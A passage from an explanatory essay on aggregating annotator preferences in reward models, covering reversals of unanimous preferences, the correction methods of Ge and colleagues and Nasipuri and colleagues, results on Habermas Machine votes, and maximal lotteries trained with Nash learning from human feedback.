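Every annotator prefers c′ to c, but the fitted model scores c higher. Compared with c, c′ has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. The larger group of annotators likes both features but cares more about the second, so for them the gain outweighs the loss. The smaller group cares only about the first feature, which it dislikes, so it prefers c′ for having less of it.

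Training sets the weights mainly from the large differences. Response a has one more unit of the first feature than b, and b has one more unit of both features than c. Both comparisons split 60–40, so the second feature seems to add little, and its fitted weight is 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the first. With those weights, c′ loses more reward than it gains.

All these rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, so a shared axis doesn't prevent the failure. The majority ranking is also achievable, because weights of 1 and 4 would produce it exactly.

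Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on majority labels returns the majority ranking whenever some choice of weights can produce it. Otherwise, the model must contradict some majority preferences, and one of these may be unanimous. No method that uses only the winner of each pair can always avoid contradicting a unanimous preference, because the winner alone doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or narrow.

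Ge and colleagues' own method therefore keeps track of unanimous pairs. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The developer must solve many small optimisation problems, and the method assumes that some set of weights can reproduce each annotator's ranking.

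Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous preferences and as many majorities as the cycles allow. A new response has no correction, so only the weighted sum can be used to score it. Their second method therefore also penalises pairs that the weighted sum alone gets wrong.

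The researchers tested both methods on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. They fitted one linear model to 500 questions at a time and counted the pairs that its weighted sum reversed.

| Pairs reversed | Bradley–Terry | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
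| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The researchers measured these errors on the same pairs they used for fitting. Each model had 768 weights for at most 3,000 pairs, so the second method may partly have memorised the votes. A test on new questions would show how much of the improvement carries over. The Bradley–Terry figure also includes some reversals that would occur even with unrestricted scores, wherever the Borda order differs from the majority's.

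The same votes could support a direct test of single-peakedness, because five people rank the same four statements, and five random rankings of four statements rarely pass.

Large reward models are more flexible than these linear ones, because training usually adjusts the features too. But Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that replacing the weighted sum with a polynomial of limited degree doesn't remove either failure. The safest check is to count how many unanimous and majority preferences the trained reward model reverses on unseen prompts.

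### Does an axis carry over to other prompts?

Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and people who weren't annotators. An axis found on one prompt may not help with another. Answers about ibuprofen range from cautious to frank, but poems about autumn may differ in tone, length and rhyme, and annotators may not share an axis for them.

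Even if the same axis applies to every prompt, the majority's position on it may differ between prompts. Suppose everyone ranks R ≻ C ≻ P when the question is about mixing medicines, and P ≻ C ≻ R when it is about boiling an egg. Both rankings fit the axis of caution. But if the two prompts are equally common and the reward model's only feature is caution, every pair splits 50–50 in the pooled data and all three scores are equal. To fit both rankings, the model needs features that combine caution with the subject of the question.

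A developer with complete rankings can avoid the problem during labelling by taking a majority vote on each pair of responses for each prompt. The axes can differ between prompts, and she doesn't need to know what they are. She needs an axis that carries over from one prompt to another only if she wants to collect fewer labels and infer the missing votes.

In that case, she should test a fixed rule for ordering responses, such as a caution score from a separate model, on prompts that she didn't use to choose the rule. If the rule works for medical questions but fails for legal ones, she can infer missing votes only on the medical prompts, and only where the majority is large enough that annotators whose rankings don't fit the order couldn't reverse it.

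### When a cycle remains

If the majorities form a cycle, one alternative to scoring is to draw a response at random from a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that, when a response drawn from it is compared with one chosen in any other way, the expected number of votes for the drawn response is at least as large as the expected number against.

For Ada, Ben and Dora, the maximal lottery gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated such a cycle with colours, standard training produced a model that always named the same, arbitrary colour. A model trained to imitate the maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time.

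That second model used a form of Nash learning from human feedback. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how many people would prefer one to the other. She then trains the language model to produce responses that win as often as possible against its strongest opponent, in practice by pitting it against versions of itself. For a single prompt, and without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery.

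If there is a Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, the lottery always selects that response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that this is the only equilibrium, even if the losing responses form a cycle, as R, P and W did when they were on separate branches of a tree around C. A developer who wants only the best response therefore doesn't need a full majority ranking.

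With an odd number of single-peaked annotators, the median peak is always the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning would choose it. In the five-annotator example, the median peak is refusal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' lottery-trained model chose the corresponding colour almost every time, whereas the model with standard training chose the compromise.

The paper with that equilibrium proof presents randomisation as a way to preserve minority preferences. But with single-peaked annotators there would be no randomisation, and the 40 per cent who rank refusal last would get a refusal every time. If the developer wants the minority's favourite to appear too, she needs a different target. Xiao and colleagues suggest making each response's probability roughly match the share of people who rank it first, which here would mean refusing 60 per cent of the time and hedging the other 40 per cent.

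Another argument for the lottery is that it has a better worst-case guarantee on average ratings. Halpern and colleagues consider annotators who privately rate every response between 0 and 1 and choose with Bradley–Terry noise, where a larger η means more decisive choices. They report that when η is large, the best possible average rating is, in the worst case, at least about η times the Borda winner's. For a maximal lottery, the factor is about η/2, and no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller one.

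A single vote can also greatly change a lottery's probabilities. In the earlier group of 101, Dora's vote created a cycle in which C beats P by 99 votes, while R beats C and P beats R by one vote each. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery therefore picks R (refusal) with 98 per cent probability, although 50 people rank it last. If Dora swapped her last two responses, C would become the Condorcet winner and the lottery would always pick it. Borda puts C first in both cases.

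Before randomising, the developer should also check whether the cycle comes from missing comparisons. Among Fishburn's five annotators, each recorded majority is by a single vote, so a lottery based on those votes would choose each response with probability one third. Adding the two missing votes would make the hedged answer the outright winner.
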